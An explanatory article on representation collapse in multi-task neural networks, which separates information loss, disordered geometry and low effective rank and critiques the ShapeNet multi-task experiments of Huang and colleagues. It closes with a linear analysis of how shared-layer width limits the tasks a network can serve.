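# Representation Collapse in Networks Trained on Several Objectives

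## What would it mean for a shared representation to collapse?

Multi-task learning trains one neural network to do several jobs on the same input. The software of a self-driving car, for example, may have to find pedestrians, estimate the distance of every pixel and predict where objects will move next, all from one camera image and within tens of milliseconds. Some researchers suspect that such networks can suffer representation collapse, in which the layers shared by all the tasks lose information that one or more tasks need, or stop keeping it organized. *Domain Expansion* (Huang, Vo and colleagues, 2026) calls this suspected failure "latent representation collapse" and describes it as a compromise, forced by conflicting training signals, that is good for none of the tasks. Other researchers already used "collapse" for other things, and the word now refers to at least three distinct conditions.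 A network can have one of them without the others, so it matters which one an experiment measured.

### One encoder, several heads

The usual multi-task network has a shared encoder and a separate head for each task. The encoder, which makes up most of the layers, turns the input into a list of numbers called the feature vector or latent representation. In the main experiments of Huang and colleagues, an image becomes 2,048 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a 2,048-dimensional space. Every head receives the same vector and turns it into an answer for its own task. A head is small and may be just a single linear layer. *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Ruder, 2017) calls this arrangement hard parameter sharing and describes it as the most common form of multi-task learning in neural networks.

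Training adjusts the network's parameters step by step so as to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers are. With M tasks there are M losses, and the plainest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_M L_M

The weights w are fixed before training begins. They matter a good deal because the losses of different tasks have different units and sizes. Vandenhende, Georgoulis and colleagues (2020) surveyed methods for labelling images pixel by pixel in *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks*. In their experiments, the best weights for one set of five tasks weighted the edge-detection loss a hundred times more than the loss for segmentation (dividing the image into labelled regions). Each head learns only from its own task's loss, but the encoder learns from all of them at once, so a change to the encoder that lowers the weighted sum can raise an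 individual task's loss.

The most dependable reason to accept that risk is that sharing an encoder saves parameters and computation. On PASCAL, an image dataset, Vandenhende and colleagues needed 80 million parameters and 167 billion operations to run five separate networks, but only 35 million parameters and 71 billion operations for one shared encoder with five heads. Sharing can also improve quality, for reasons Ruder takes mostly from earlier work by Rich Caruana. Label noise differs between tasks, so features that serve several tasks are less likely to fit the noise in one dataset. A feature that is hard to learn from task A's labels may be easy to learn from task B's, and A can then use it too.

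Evidence for these gains in quality is mixed. *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves* (2025), a study of predicting the protein targets of drug compounds, reports that joint training produced nominally significant improvements in ranking positives over negatives on 137 tasks. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) tested the common belief that joint training helps most when data are scarce. When they cut their training set from 3.9 million images to about 200,000, most tasks performed worse when trained in pairs than when trained alone.

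### Negative transfer and the single-task control

Negative transfer occurs when a network performs worse on a task after joint training than after training on that task alone. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, complained that researchers usually described it without a rigorous definition. They were writing about networks that learn one task and then a related one, but the complaint also applies to joint training. A poor score from a multi-task network isn't enough to show negative transfer, since the task may simply be hard. The score must be compared with a single-task control, which is the same network trained only on that task.

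The size of the control networks can reverse the result. In one of their settings, Standley and colleagues compared a five-task network with five single-task networks of the same size, and the shared network's total loss was 19.00% worse. They then shrank the single-task networks until all five together took as much compute to run as the shared one, and the shared network's loss was 0.34% better. The equal-compute comparison is the right one for an engineer with a fixed compute budget, but the equal-size comparison is more relevant to collapse because it holds the encoder constant and changes only the tasks it is trained on. Even then, a worse result for the shared network may mean only that five tasks need more capacity than one.

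Vandenhende and colleagues summarise such comparisons in one number. They take each task's relative change against the single-task control, flip the sign where a lower score is better, and average over the tasks. On PASCAL the plain shared network scored −2.86%, but segmentation fell from 66.2 to 63.8 while edge detection rose slightly, from 68.8 to 69.2. A claim about what *some* tasks lose should therefore rest on the results for each task. *Teacher-guided multi-task learning for integrated plasma monitoring on EAST* (2026), a study of four monitoring tasks at a fusion experiment, counts negative transfer whenever any task falls below its own control. All ten of the best ordinary multi-task models showed it, with one task below its control in every model and another always above.

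Comparing joint training with poorly tuned single-task networks can hide the effect altogether. Vandenhende and colleagues searched over twelve combinations of optimiser, batch size and learning rate, and the apparent benefit of joint training grew markedly when they compared it with single-task networks at poor settings. Poorly chosen loss weights can instead make sharing look worse than it is. *ForkMerge* (2023), which studies training a target task with the help of auxiliary ones, therefore calls negative transfer weak if a better weight on the auxiliary loss might remove it, and strong if it persists at every positive weight.

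Even strong negative transfer does not establish collapse. Standley and colleagues list several possible causes of negative transfer: tasks that must learn at different rates, one task that dominates training, and gradients that interfere. Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, points instead to limited shared capacity and tasks with little in common. A head may also overfit, or be too simple for its task, even when nothing is wrong with the encoder. Collapse is a property of the feature vector, so testing for it requires examining that vector.

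### Information loss

The gravest condition is information loss, in which no decoder, however powerful, can recover a task's target from the latent representation as well as from the input. Santoso, Fadil and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropic Yet Undecodable*, a study of text encoders, give a definition that carries over directly. Write X for the input, Z for the representation, Y for the target, and H for entropy, the uncertainty that remains about a quantity. The loss is then

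Δ = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X),

the extra uncertainty about the target for someone who has only the features. It cannot be negative, because the encoder has no source of information besides the input, and it is zero when the features preserve everything the input had to offer about Y.

Nobody can compute Δ directly for a realistic network, because that requires the true probabilities. But one can freeze the encoder, train a decoder on its features, and measure the decoder's error. Santoso and colleagues show that the expected log-loss of any such decoder is the sum of three terms: the uncertainty already present in the input, Δ itself, and a mismatch term for how far the decoder falls short of the best possible one. None of the terms can be negative, so a low error means Δ is also low. A high error is ambiguous, because the features may lack the information or the decoder may have failed to extract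 it.

The standard decoder is the linear probe, a linear model fitted on frozen features, which Alain and Bengio described in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The fitting problem is convex, so it has no bad local solutions. The probe measures only how well a flat boundary separates the classes. Suppose that two features each take the value +1 or −1 at random and that the target is their product. A linear probe does no better than chance, while a small nonlinear network gets every case right. A claim of information loss therefore requires testing nonlinear probes too.

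A more powerful probe carries the opposite risk, that it may learn the task by itself and its accuracy will be wrongly attributed to the features. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each distinct word a random label, so that nothing about language could help, and measured how well the same kind of probe learned the labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer ones at similar accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, notes that when selectivity is low, one cannot tell whether the probe used task-relevant structure or spurious features.

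*Refit the Probe* (2026) gives an example of the full procedure. On the parity of a sequence of bits, probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 0.498 and 0.502, which is chance, while probes trained on the true labels scored at least 0.9997. In another test, a linear probe scored only 0.560 and a probe with one hidden layer scored 0.525, which makes it less likely that the information was present in a form the linear probe couldn't read.

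Taken literally, the definition of information loss is almost impossible to satisfy on a finite dataset. An encoder that gives each of a million images a slightly different vector has lost no information, because some decoder could look up every answer in a table. Experiments can support the weaker claim that several kinds of decoder, trained on a stated amount of data, do worse on new inputs with the shared features than with the features of a single-task control.

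### Disordered geometry

The second condition is disordered geometry, in which the arrangement of the features is unrelated to the target. Inputs with similar targets do not lie near one another, and the classes do not form clusters. A probe may still recover the target perfectly from these features.

For a numerical target, such as the angle from which a camera sees an object, the usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. One ranks many pairs of inputs by the distance between their feature vectors, ranks the same pairs by the distance between their targets, and correlates the two rankings. A value of 1 means that pairs further apart in the target are always further apart in the features, and a value near 0 means that feature distance is no guide to target distance.

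For classes, the V-measure scores how well clusters of the features match the class labels. One runs a clustering algorithm on the features without the labels, then computes the homogeneity and completeness of the clusters. Homogeneity is 1 − H(class | cluster)/H(class), which reaches 1 when each cluster contains members of a single class. Completeness is 1 − H(cluster | class)/H(cluster), which reaches 1 when all members of a class are in the same cluster. The V-measure is the harmonic mean of the two, so a clustering that does badly on either scores low.

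A network can identify a target accurately from features that don't cluster by that target at all. In one experiment by Huang and colleagues, a network trained with a plain weighted sum of losses identified which 3D model an image showed with an accuracy of 0.99, from features whose V-measure for the same target was 0.00. They treat this as evidence of collapse. The V-measure is evidence of disordered geometry, but the accuracy is fairly direct evidence that the features kept the information about that target.

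Santoso and colleagues came across a simpler case. One of their encoders, asked to match each clean sentence to its own entry in a gallery, succeeded 0.76% of the time. Its vectors all shared a large common component, which swamped the differences between them. After subtraction of the mean vector the figure was 100%. The information had been there throughout, and the similarity score could not get at it. (With corrupted sentences the same correction achieved almost nothing, a rise from 0.75% to 1.58%, so a bad mean was not that encoder's only trouble.)

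How much disorder matters depends on how the features are used. A trained head can ignore every direction except the one relevant to its task. But similarity search, clustering and nearest-neighbour classification rely on raw distances, so disordered features are nearly useless for them.

### Low effective rank

The third condition concerns the features alone, without regard to any target. Across a dataset the feature vectors vary more in some directions than in others, and when nearly all the variance lies in a few directions the representation has low effective rank. To compute it, one takes the strength of each principal direction, divides by the total to get shares p₁, p₂, … that sum to 1, and forms

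effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

the exponential of the entropy of the shares. It equals 1 when a single direction holds everything, and it equals the number of dimensions when all directions are equally strong.

This use of "collapse" suits self-supervised learning, where a network learns without labels, often by using its features for one part of an input to predict its features for another. An encoder that gives every input the same vector meets that objective perfectly but is useless. *Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the word for features that converge to a trivial solution or a low-rank subspace, and tracks effective rank to detect it. In a supervised network, labels prevent the trivial solution, so it is less clear what a low rank means.

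If a representation has four directions whose shares of the variance are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, its entropy is about 0.168 and its effective rank is about 1.18, so by this measure it is nearly one-dimensional. The second direction can still hold a readable yes-or-no label. If the total variance is 1, a balanced label with 1% of it sits at +0.1 for yes and −0.1 for no. When noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is added, a threshold at zero misreads the label only if the noise exceeds ten standard deviations, which in practice never happens. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the threshold misreads about 16% of cases. The label's readability depends on the size of the signal relative to the noise in the same direction, which the direction's share of the total variance does not measure.

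The same four directions also show how the conditions overlap. If the label is independent of the other directions, and we ignore the noise, the average squared distance is 1.98 between two examples with the same label and 2.02 between two with different labels. A clustering algorithm would group the examples by whatever varies along the first direction, so the V-measure for the label would be near zero. For this label, the representation therefore has low effective rank and disordered geometry but has lost no information.

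Low variance can make a feature harder to decode even when no information is lost. A decoder that has to turn ±0.1 into ±1 needs a weight of 10, and common training methods penalise large weights. Santoso and colleagues calculate the effect for a linear decoder with a fixed weight penalty and a representation with two directions. Shifting the variances from 1.8 and 0.2 to 1.2 and 0.8 raises the effective rank from 1.38 to 1.96. The decoder's error on a target in the weak direction then falls from 0.69 to 0.31, while its error on a target in the strong direction rises from 0.13 to 0.21. Both errors change even though the shift is reversible and so preserves all the information.

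Effective rank also has more than one definition. Santoso and colleagues calculate the shares from the variances, as above. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) calculates them from the singular values of the feature matrix, which for centred features are proportional to the square roots of the variances. With that definition, the four-direction example has an effective rank of about 2.23 instead of 1.18. Figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same definition.

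RankMe is also the best argument for taking rank seriously. Garrido and colleagues trained 110 self-supervised image models by five methods and tested them on 11 datasets. Within a method, higher rank generally went with better accuracy for linear, nonlinear and nearest-neighbour classifiers. They call high rank a necessary condition for good performance. The label in the 1% direction shows that high rank is not logically necessary, but the pattern holds in their setting, where one test set has 8,142 classes and a few directions would hardly be enough. They also caution that the best model on one dataset did not have the highest rank, and that one should use the measure only to compare runs of the same method.

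### High rank without the information

High rank does not guarantee that a representation contains any information about a given task. Santoso and colleagues prove this with a two-line construction. The input consists of the target and an independent block of Gaussian noise, and the encoder passes on the noise and drops the target. The features then have full rank, with equal variance in every direction, but contain zero information about the target. A multi-task network could reach the same result less artificially by filling all its directions with information needed for tasks A and B and keeping none for task C.

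Their trained encoders come close to this. The encoders had to match heavily corrupted sentences to the clean originals among 40,000. Two of them had nearly the same effective rank, 15.76 and 15.82, but one found the right sentence 13.46% of the time and the other 98.80%. In a version of the test where the network also had to estimate the sentence's length, a third encoder with a rank of only 4.79 found 97.34%, while the weaker of the first two found 6.31%. These ranks come from averaged vectors. Measured token by token, rank does separate the first two encoders, at 15.76 and 33.04, but it still places the third, at 9.72, below the one that failed. Each result comes from a single training run, and failed retrieval shows that the content is hard to access, not necessarily that it is lost.

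A network's representation can even take up more dimensions when the network sees less of its environment. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), transformers with a partial view needed on average 27 or 28 principal components to cover 95% of the variance, against 16 for those with the full view, and the order was the same in all ten comparisons. With the full view, a network could break the problem into separate factors and store it compactly. Other papers find a loose link between rank and performance. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) found that the order of its encoders by effective rank did not match their order by how well they detected disease. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) measured the rank of an output weight matrix in 108 small language models and describes that rank as predictive of performance but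 not deterministic.

In *Representations Have Trajectories*, Gowda and Mittal (2026) found no detectable relation between the rank of a network's representations and the number of directions its task required. They studied 2,268 small synthetic networks, each of which had to imitate a linear map. They controlled the number of directions required by setting the map's rank to 1, 4, 16, 24, 32 or 64, then recorded the lowest rank they observed in any layer. Its Spearman correlation with the rank of the task was 0.0040 for effective rank and 0.0076 for stable rank, a related measure that is more sensitive to a single dominant direction. The average lowest effective rank stayed between 8.89 and 9.01 across all six task ranks.

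The result is more a warning about the measure than a finding about learning. Every network had one task, so the result is not evidence about sharing. The training set had 32 examples, and features computed on 32 examples cannot have a rank above 32, whatever the task. Half of the grid started from rank-one weights, and about 42% of the networks were stuck in a rank-one state and almost never learned the task. When Gowda and Mittal repeated the grid with two more random seeds, every network that ended in this state was already there at the first check, after one training step.

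Their image classifiers also include accurate networks with low rank and failed networks with high rank. One convolutional network reached 90.35% accuracy on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset with a stable rank of about 1.05 in its narrowest layer, though its effective rank there was above 10. Eighteen others kept a high stable rank throughout and learned nothing, because their gradients had vanished. Rank reliably indicated failure only at its minimum, where all 41 convolutional networks stuck at rank one by both measures performed at chance. A low rank somewhere in a network can thus come from its depth, its activation function or its initial weights, before any task has shaped the features. Rank comparisons therefore need a single-task control as much as accuracy comparisons do.

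## Does a plain sum of losses make the representation collapse?

Huang and colleagues tested this by training an image encoder on five targets at once with a plain weighted sum of losses. They then froze the encoder and measured how well simple heads could recover each target from its features. With one choice of losses, the heads could recover almost nothing about the camera's angle. With another, they recovered the angles well but misclassified most of the objects. Neither choice degraded every target, and the experiment included no single-task networks for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from training on several targets together.

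### The definition

Huang and colleagues write in the paper's introduction that a collapsed network "carves out only a small, compromised region of the latent space", which partly satisfies every objective but excels at none. In the problem statement, they call the features suboptimal for all objectives. On their conference poster, they write that the losses pull the features in different directions and leave a "shrunken latent space", which often makes the model perform worse.

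These wordings call for different measurements. A shrunken space should have low effective rank or low total variance, and the paper reports neither. "Suboptimal" implies a comparison with better features the network could have had, most naturally those of a single-task control. Huang and colleagues measured the heads' errors and the geometry of the features, using Spearman's correlation for the numerical targets and the V-measure for the classes. They count low scores on the two geometric measures as collapse but set no threshold for "low".

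### The network and its losses

The roughly 30,000 images show objects from ShapeNet, a library of 3D models, with ten models from each category. Three of the five targets are pose angles: azimuth (the horizontal direction of the view), from −π/2 to π/2 radians, and elevation and in-plane rotation, both from −π/4 to π/4. The other two are the object's category, such as chair or boat, and its identity (which model the image shows). The encoder, a standard 50-layer image network called ResNet-50, turns each image into 2,048 features.

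Here all five losses act directly on the encoder's features. In multi-task training, each loss usually compares a head's output with the correct answer, so the encoder can arrange its features in any way the head can use. Huang and colleagues fitted a linear head for each target only after freezing the encoder, so the heads are linear probes and had no influence on the encoder.

Both kinds of loss in the experiment depend on the distance d between feature vectors. For an image i and a partner j, the basic term is

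−ln [ exp(−d(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(−d(i, k)/τ) ],

which falls as j moves closer to i relative to the other images k. The constant τ, here 2, controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in distance. The two losses differ in which images serve as j and k:

- In Rank-N-Contrast, a ranking loss, every other image in the batch takes a turn as j, and k runs over the images whose labels are at least as far from i's label as j's label is. The loss is low when the features have the same order of distances as the labels.
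- In SupCon, short for supervised contrastive loss, only images of i's own class serve as j, and k runs over all the other images. The loss draws each class into a cluster and pushes the clusters apart.

Objective Set 1 uses the ranking loss for all five targets, with equal weights:

L = L_azimuth + L_elevation + L_rotation + L_category + L_identity

Objective Set 2 keeps the ranking loss for the angles but uses the contrastive loss for the two class labels, with a much smaller weight:

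L = L_azimuth + L_elevation + L_rotation + 0.02 L_category + 0.02 L_identity

Ranking is an odd choice for class labels, because it requires a distance between them. An azimuth of 10° is closer to 20° than to 80°, but a chair is not naturally closer to a boat than to a lamp. Huang and colleagues say they assigned numerical coordinates to attributes, but not how far apart they placed the categories. If they just numbered the categories, the loss in Set 1 required the features to follow an arbitrary order.

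They also trained the same encoder with three multi-task optimisers, FAMO, Nash-MTL and IMTL, which rebalance the tasks' losses or gradients during training. The table gives the ShapeNet results. Within each cell, angles are in the order azimuth, elevation, rotation, and class labels are in the order category, identity.

| Losses | Measure | Plain sum | FAMO | Nash-MTL | IMTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
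| Set 1 | Mean error, angles | 0.12, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.12, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.11, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.14, 0.11, 0.12 |
| Set 1 | Accuracy, classes | 0.28, 0.37 | 0.19, 0.18 | 0.17, 0.13 | 0.92, 0.79 |
| Set 1 | Spearman, angles | 0.41, 0.34, 0.35 | 0.49, 0.41, 0.42 | 0.38, 0.41, 0.42 | 0.31, 0.16, 0.16 |
| Set 1 | V-measure, classes | 0.16, 0.14 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.39, 0.28 |
| Set 2 | Mean error, angles | 0.77, 0.38, 0.38 | 0.19, 0.14, 0.13 | 0.12, 0.08, 0.09 | 0.15, 0.11, 0.13 |
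| Set 2 | Accuracy, classes | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.99 |
| Set 2 | Spearman, angles | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.28, 0.23, 0.22 | 0.45, 0.39, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.18, 0.16 |
| Set 2 | V-measure, classes | 0.99, 0.00 | 0.99, 0.00 | 0.15, 0.00 | 0.99, 0.00 |

### Pose disappears in Set 2

The damage is clearest in the angle errors for the plain sum in Set 2. The heads on the plain-sum encoder had errors of 0.77 for azimuth and 0.38 for each of the other two angles, only 2% or 3% lower than those of a head that ignores the image. If an angle is equally likely to lie anywhere between −a and a, the best constant guess is zero, and its average error is a/2. This gives π/4, or about 0.785, for azimuth and π/8, or about 0.393, for the other two angles.

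This calculation assumes that the errors are in radians, although the paper heads the column with a degree sign. The paper gives the ranges of the angles in radians, and all three errors fall just below the values for a constant guess. The plain sum's azimuth error is also about twice its other two errors, as expected if the heads had learned nothing about pose, since azimuth has twice the range. If the errors were in degrees, an average of 0.77 would mean almost perfect pose estimation. In a similar experiment with rotated digits, where the angle has the same range as azimuth, the paper labels the error column in radians and the plain sum's error is 0.73. Converted to degrees, the average ShapeNet errors are about 44, 22 and 22.

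Set 1 used the same images, encoder and angle losses, and the plain sum produced errors of only 0.12, 0.09 and 0.09. Changing the loss for category and identity was enough to make the pose unreadable, even though the new losses had a fiftieth of the weight. A plain sum over five targets therefore does not always destroy pose information in this network, but it did when combined with a loss that draws all images of a class together, whatever their angle.

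The Nash-MTL result shows that the five targets were compatible. With the losses of Set 2, Nash-MTL produced features from which linear heads read category and identity with an accuracy of 0.99, and the angles with errors of 0.12, 0.08 and 0.09 radians (about 7, 5 and 5 degrees). So 2,048 features were enough for all five targets, and training with the plain sum arrived at a worse encoder. Other fixed weights might have led to a better one. Huang and colleagues report only one pair of weights, 1.0 and 0.02, and they report no search and don't explain the choice. In the pixel-labelling experiments of Vandenhende and colleagues, the best weights for two tasks differed by a factor of a hundred, so 0.02 may not be small enough. The harm to pose may therefore be what *ForkMerge* calls weak, meaning that it would disappear at a better weight.

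A linear head can also fail when the information is still present. Suppose the encoder stored azimuth along one direction, but with a plus sign for half of the models and a minus sign for the other half. The two halves would cancel across the whole dataset, and a linear head would find no relation to azimuth. A nonlinear head could identify the model and then apply the right sign. Features that form tight clusters by class might have such a layout, because the contrastive loss does not require neighbouring clusters to arrange their members in the same way.

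The pose might also survive as very small differences within each cluster, which a linear head can read only with large weights. Ordinary training may take a long time to reach such weights, and the paper does not give the learning rate or the number of training steps for the heads. Two simple tests would have settled much of this. One is a nonlinear probe, and the other is a linear probe fitted after rescaling every principal direction of the features to the same variance. Without these tests, the result shows only that a linear head of the kind used in the paper could not read the pose. It is reasonable to suspect that the information was lost, but the experiment did not test for that.

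### Identity remains readable without forming clusters

Identity in Set 2 shows the opposite pattern, with an accuracy of 0.99 and a V-measure of 0.00 under all four training methods. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a "superficial shortcut". But they fitted the heads after freezing the encoder, and a linear layer can only add up features that are already there. A shortcut usually means a cue that fails when conditions change, and they did not test under changed conditions.

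The labelling scheme probably made the identity score of zero unavoidable. If every model had its own label and the features clustered perfectly by category, each cluster would narrow the identity down to ten models, and the V-measure for identity would be well above zero (0.67 with ten categories). A score of 0.00 alongside 0.99 for category suggests that the identity labels repeat across categories, so that the third chair and the third boat are both number 3. Category and identity are then independent, and a clustering that matches one cannot match the other, although the features can still contain both.

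The results for category under Nash-MTL are similar. In Set 2, its features had a V-measure of only 0.15 for category, compared with 0.99 for the other three methods, yet the head was just as accurate and the angle errors were the lowest of the four. Although its encoder clustered the classes worst, it would be the best choice for reading all five targets from one feature vector.

The heads must have been tested on object models that also appeared in training, because the network could not predict the arbitrary number assigned to a model it had never seen. The 0.99 accuracy for category therefore means, at best, that the network recognised familiar objects from new angles. It does not measure how well the network would classify an unfamiliar object, such as a new chair.

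### How high could the geometric scores go?

The Spearman correlations for the angles also look worse than they are, because three independent targets have to share one set of distances. If one ranking has correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ with three rankings that are independent of one another, then

ρ₁² + ρ₂² + ρ₃² ≤ 1.

If the three angles vary independently across the images, an encoder that treats them equally can score at most 1/√3 (about 0.58) for each, even if it stores each angle exactly and on its own axis. If the distances must also follow category and identity to the same degree, the limit falls to 1/√5 (about 0.45).

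In Set 1, where all five targets had ranking losses of equal weight, the plain sum scored 0.41, 0.34 and 0.35. These scores are fairly close to 0.45, the limit for a single set of distances, so the space is probably less disordered than a comparison with a perfect score of 1 would suggest. The heads' small errors on the same features are consistent with this. The paper's own method scored 0.95, 0.87 and 0.85. These scores exceed this limit, so they must come from separate features for each angle rather than from distances between whole feature vectors. Comparing them directly with whole-vector scores would exaggerate the disorder in the plain-sum encoder.

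The limit does not explain the correlations of 0.01 in Set 2, where the V-measure of 0.99 indicates that distances followed category almost exclusively. Correlations this low do not by themselves rule out pose information in directions of small variance. But the linear heads also failed, which makes Set 2 more serious than a case of disordered geometry.

### Category and identity suffer in Set 1

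When every target has a ranking loss, the plain-sum encoder preserves the angles but loses much of the information about the class labels. The heads on this encoder predicted the right category for 28% of images and the right identity for 37%. If the identity labels run from one to ten in every category, random guessing would get about 10% right. Some identity information was therefore readable, but accuracy was far below the 99% in Set 2.

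Two of the optimisers made this worse. FAMO's accuracies were 0.19 for category and 0.18 for identity, and Nash-MTL's were 0.17 and 0.13, with angle errors almost identical to the plain sum's. IMTL did much better, with accuracies of 0.92 and 0.79, but its angle errors were somewhat larger. Nash-MTL preserved all five targets best in Set 2 but was the worst at identifying objects in Set 1. Anyone who explains collapse as a general result of adding up losses would have to account for this reversal, and for why methods designed to balance the tasks sometimes did worse than the plain sum.

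The plain sum's poor accuracy may be partly due to the ranking loss, which relies on an arbitrary order of categories. Training a network on category alone with the same loss would show how much. The paper's closest substitute for that test is again its own method, which applies the ranking losses to separate directions of the feature space and reaches accuracies of 0.99 and 0.97. So the ranking loss can train this encoder to tell the classes apart when it has its own direction. Interference between the targets is therefore a credible explanation for the plain sum's poor accuracy, though using separate directions also changes what each head receives.

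As with pose in Set 2, there was no nonlinear probe to test whether the class information had gone.

### Gaze and rotated digits

Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other datasets. One of them, Rotated MNIST, consists of handwritten digits rotated by random angles between −π/2 and π/2, and the targets are the angle and the digit. With a smaller encoder, ResNet-18, and a contrastive loss for the digits, the network trained on the plain sum again lost the angle. Its angle error was 0.73, compared with 0.785 for a constant guess, while its digit accuracy was 0.99. With ranking losses for both targets, the angle error was 0.14 and the digit accuracy fell to 0.78. The pattern seen on ShapeNet also appears with only two targets, so it does not require many tasks to share an encoder.

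The optimisers' results differed from those on ShapeNet. With the contrastive digit loss, FAMO and IMTL both reduced the angle error to 0.14, but Nash-MTL, which had recovered pose on ShapeNet, had an error of 0.74. With ranking losses for both targets, all three optimisers classified digits slightly better than the plain sum, scoring 0.82 to 0.87, whereas two of them had done worse on ShapeNet.

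MPIIGaze contains photographs of people's eyes. Huang and colleagues used about 30,000 images from 15 participants and trained networks to predict the three components of gaze direction and the participant's identity. The damage was milder on this dataset. With a contrastive loss for identity, the plain sum had an error of 0.06 on the third component of gaze, against 0.03 for each optimiser, but all four methods had the same error of 0.01 on the first component. The paper does not give the spread of the gaze directions, so we can't tell whether an error of 0.06 is close to what a constant guess would score. With ranking losses for all targets, the plain sum predicted gaze about as well as the optimisers did and identified the participant 49% of the time, compared with 18% for FAMO, 36% for Nash-MTL and 85% for IMTL.

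Both datasets have only one class label, so there was no second, independent label for the clusters to form around. With the contrastive loss, every method scored at least 0.95 for the digit and 0.99 for the participant, which supports the explanation for the zero V-measure on ShapeNet.

Huang and colleagues also tried to predict one image's feature vector from another's by adding the changes in the targets between the two. They compared the prediction with the true vector by cosine similarity. In Set 2 the plain sum scored higher than all three optimisers on every dataset: 0.42 on ShapeNet, 0.63 on MPIIGaze and 0.71 on Rotated MNIST. Yet the heads predicted angles or gaze least accurately from the plain-sum encoders, apart from a near tie with Nash-MTL on the digits. The plain sum probably scored high because the class alone predicts most of the vector when all images of a class have nearly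 the same features. A high score on this test therefore doesn't show that an encoder has kept what each task needs.

### No single-task networks and no repeated runs

The missing single-task control matters most for the definition. Suppose a linear head reached an error of 0.08 on the same ResNet-50 trained with the azimuth loss alone. The plain sum's error of 0.12 in Set 1 would then be modestly worse, and its 0.77 in Set 2 far worse. If the single-task error were 0.12 instead, joint training in Set 1 would not have hurt azimuth prediction at all. The geometric scores need the same control. A network trained on azimuth alone does not have to share its distances with other targets, so its Spearman correlation could approach 1. Comparing it with the jointly trained network would separate the effect of sharing from the limits of the loss and the encoder.

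A control would hardly change the conclusion about the worst results. Nash-MTL's pose errors in Set 2 already show that the encoder could do far better than it did with the plain sum, and IMTL's accuracies show the same for category and identity in Set 1. The plain sum's features were therefore suboptimal for some targets, but the definition of collapse requires them to be suboptimal for all. In Set 2, the plain sum's heads identified category and identity with an accuracy of 0.99, which leaves almost no room for improvement. The plain sum seems to have favored one group of tasks at another's expense rather than produced a compromise that was poor for all of them.

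*Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2025) presents experiments and theory in which learning several tasks leads a network to represent separate factors along roughly perpendicular directions. Joint training therefore does not necessarily produce tangled features.

The baseline scores are reported without a spread over random seeds. Chance is unlikely to explain the wide gap between 0.77 and 0.12, especially since the plain sum lost the angle on both ShapeNet and Rotated MNIST. But chance could explain why Nash-MTL kept the angles on one dataset and lost them on the other. On the digits, the four errors in Set 2 were 0.73, 0.14, 0.74 and 0.14, so an encoder either learned the rotation or missed it almost entirely. When outcomes split like that, a different random start may move a method from one group to the other, and only repeated runs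 can show how often this happens.

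## When is a shared layer too small to serve every task?

A shared layer is too small when the tasks together depend on more separate features of the input than the layer can pass on. For linear networks, a formula gives exactly which tasks will perform worse and by how much. No such formula exists for nonlinear networks, but very narrow ones show a similar loss, which shrinks as the networks get wider. The number of tasks is a poor guide to the width they need, since a hundred tasks may all depend on the same three features. Too little width also doesn't explain every collapse, since the ShapeNet encoder collapsed even though its 2,048 features were enough for all five targets.

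### Which directions a linear network keeps

Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, analysed about the simplest network that has a shared layer and separate heads. The network takes d numbers as input and predicts one number for each of k tasks. The shared layer multiplies the input by a matrix B to produce r features, and the head for task i sums those features with weights Aᵢ. Together, the two steps apply a single vector of d weights, BAᵢ, to the input. The only restriction that sharing imposes is that this vector must be a linear combination of the r columns of B.

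A linear model trained on task i alone has an optimal weight vector θᵢ. If the shared layer's width r is at least the number of tasks k, the layer can hold θ₁, θ₂, …, θₖ as columns, and each task's head can select its own column. Wu and colleagues state in their first proposition that this is an optimum of the joint loss. A layer with one feature per task therefore need not make any task worse.

When r is smaller than k, some tasks may have to lose accuracy. The result for this case assumes that all tasks have the same inputs, as they do when one image carries several labels. It is easiest to follow when the inputs are whitened, meaning that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. The squared error of task i then exceeds its single-task value by

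‖θᵢ − BAᵢ‖².

The best possible head reduces this to the squared length of the part of θᵢ that lies outside the r directions kept by the shared layer. To find the best directions for all tasks together, one forms the matrix

M = w₁θ₁θ₁ᵀ + w₂θ₂θ₂ᵀ + … + wₖθₖθₖᵀ,

where the w's are the loss weights. The optimal layer keeps the r eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues and drops the rest. The dropped eigenvalues add up to the weighted error that remains.

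Suppose three tasks have perpendicular vectors of length 3, 2 and 1, each with a weight of 1. The eigenvalues are the squared lengths, 9, 4 and 1. A layer with two features keeps the first two directions and drops the third, so the third task's head can do no better than always predict the average answer. If the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, the features contain no information about the third target. Effective rank would not reveal this loss, because the two remaining features can be equally strong.

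Raising the third task's weight to 5 changes the eigenvalues to 9, 4 and 5. The layer now keeps the first and third directions, so the second task gets nothing from it. The switch happens abruptly at a weight of 4, with the third task getting nothing at 3.9 and all it needs at 4.1. By the definition in *ForkMerge*, the harm to the third task is weak, because a better weight removes it. But no set of weights allows two features to serve all three tasks.

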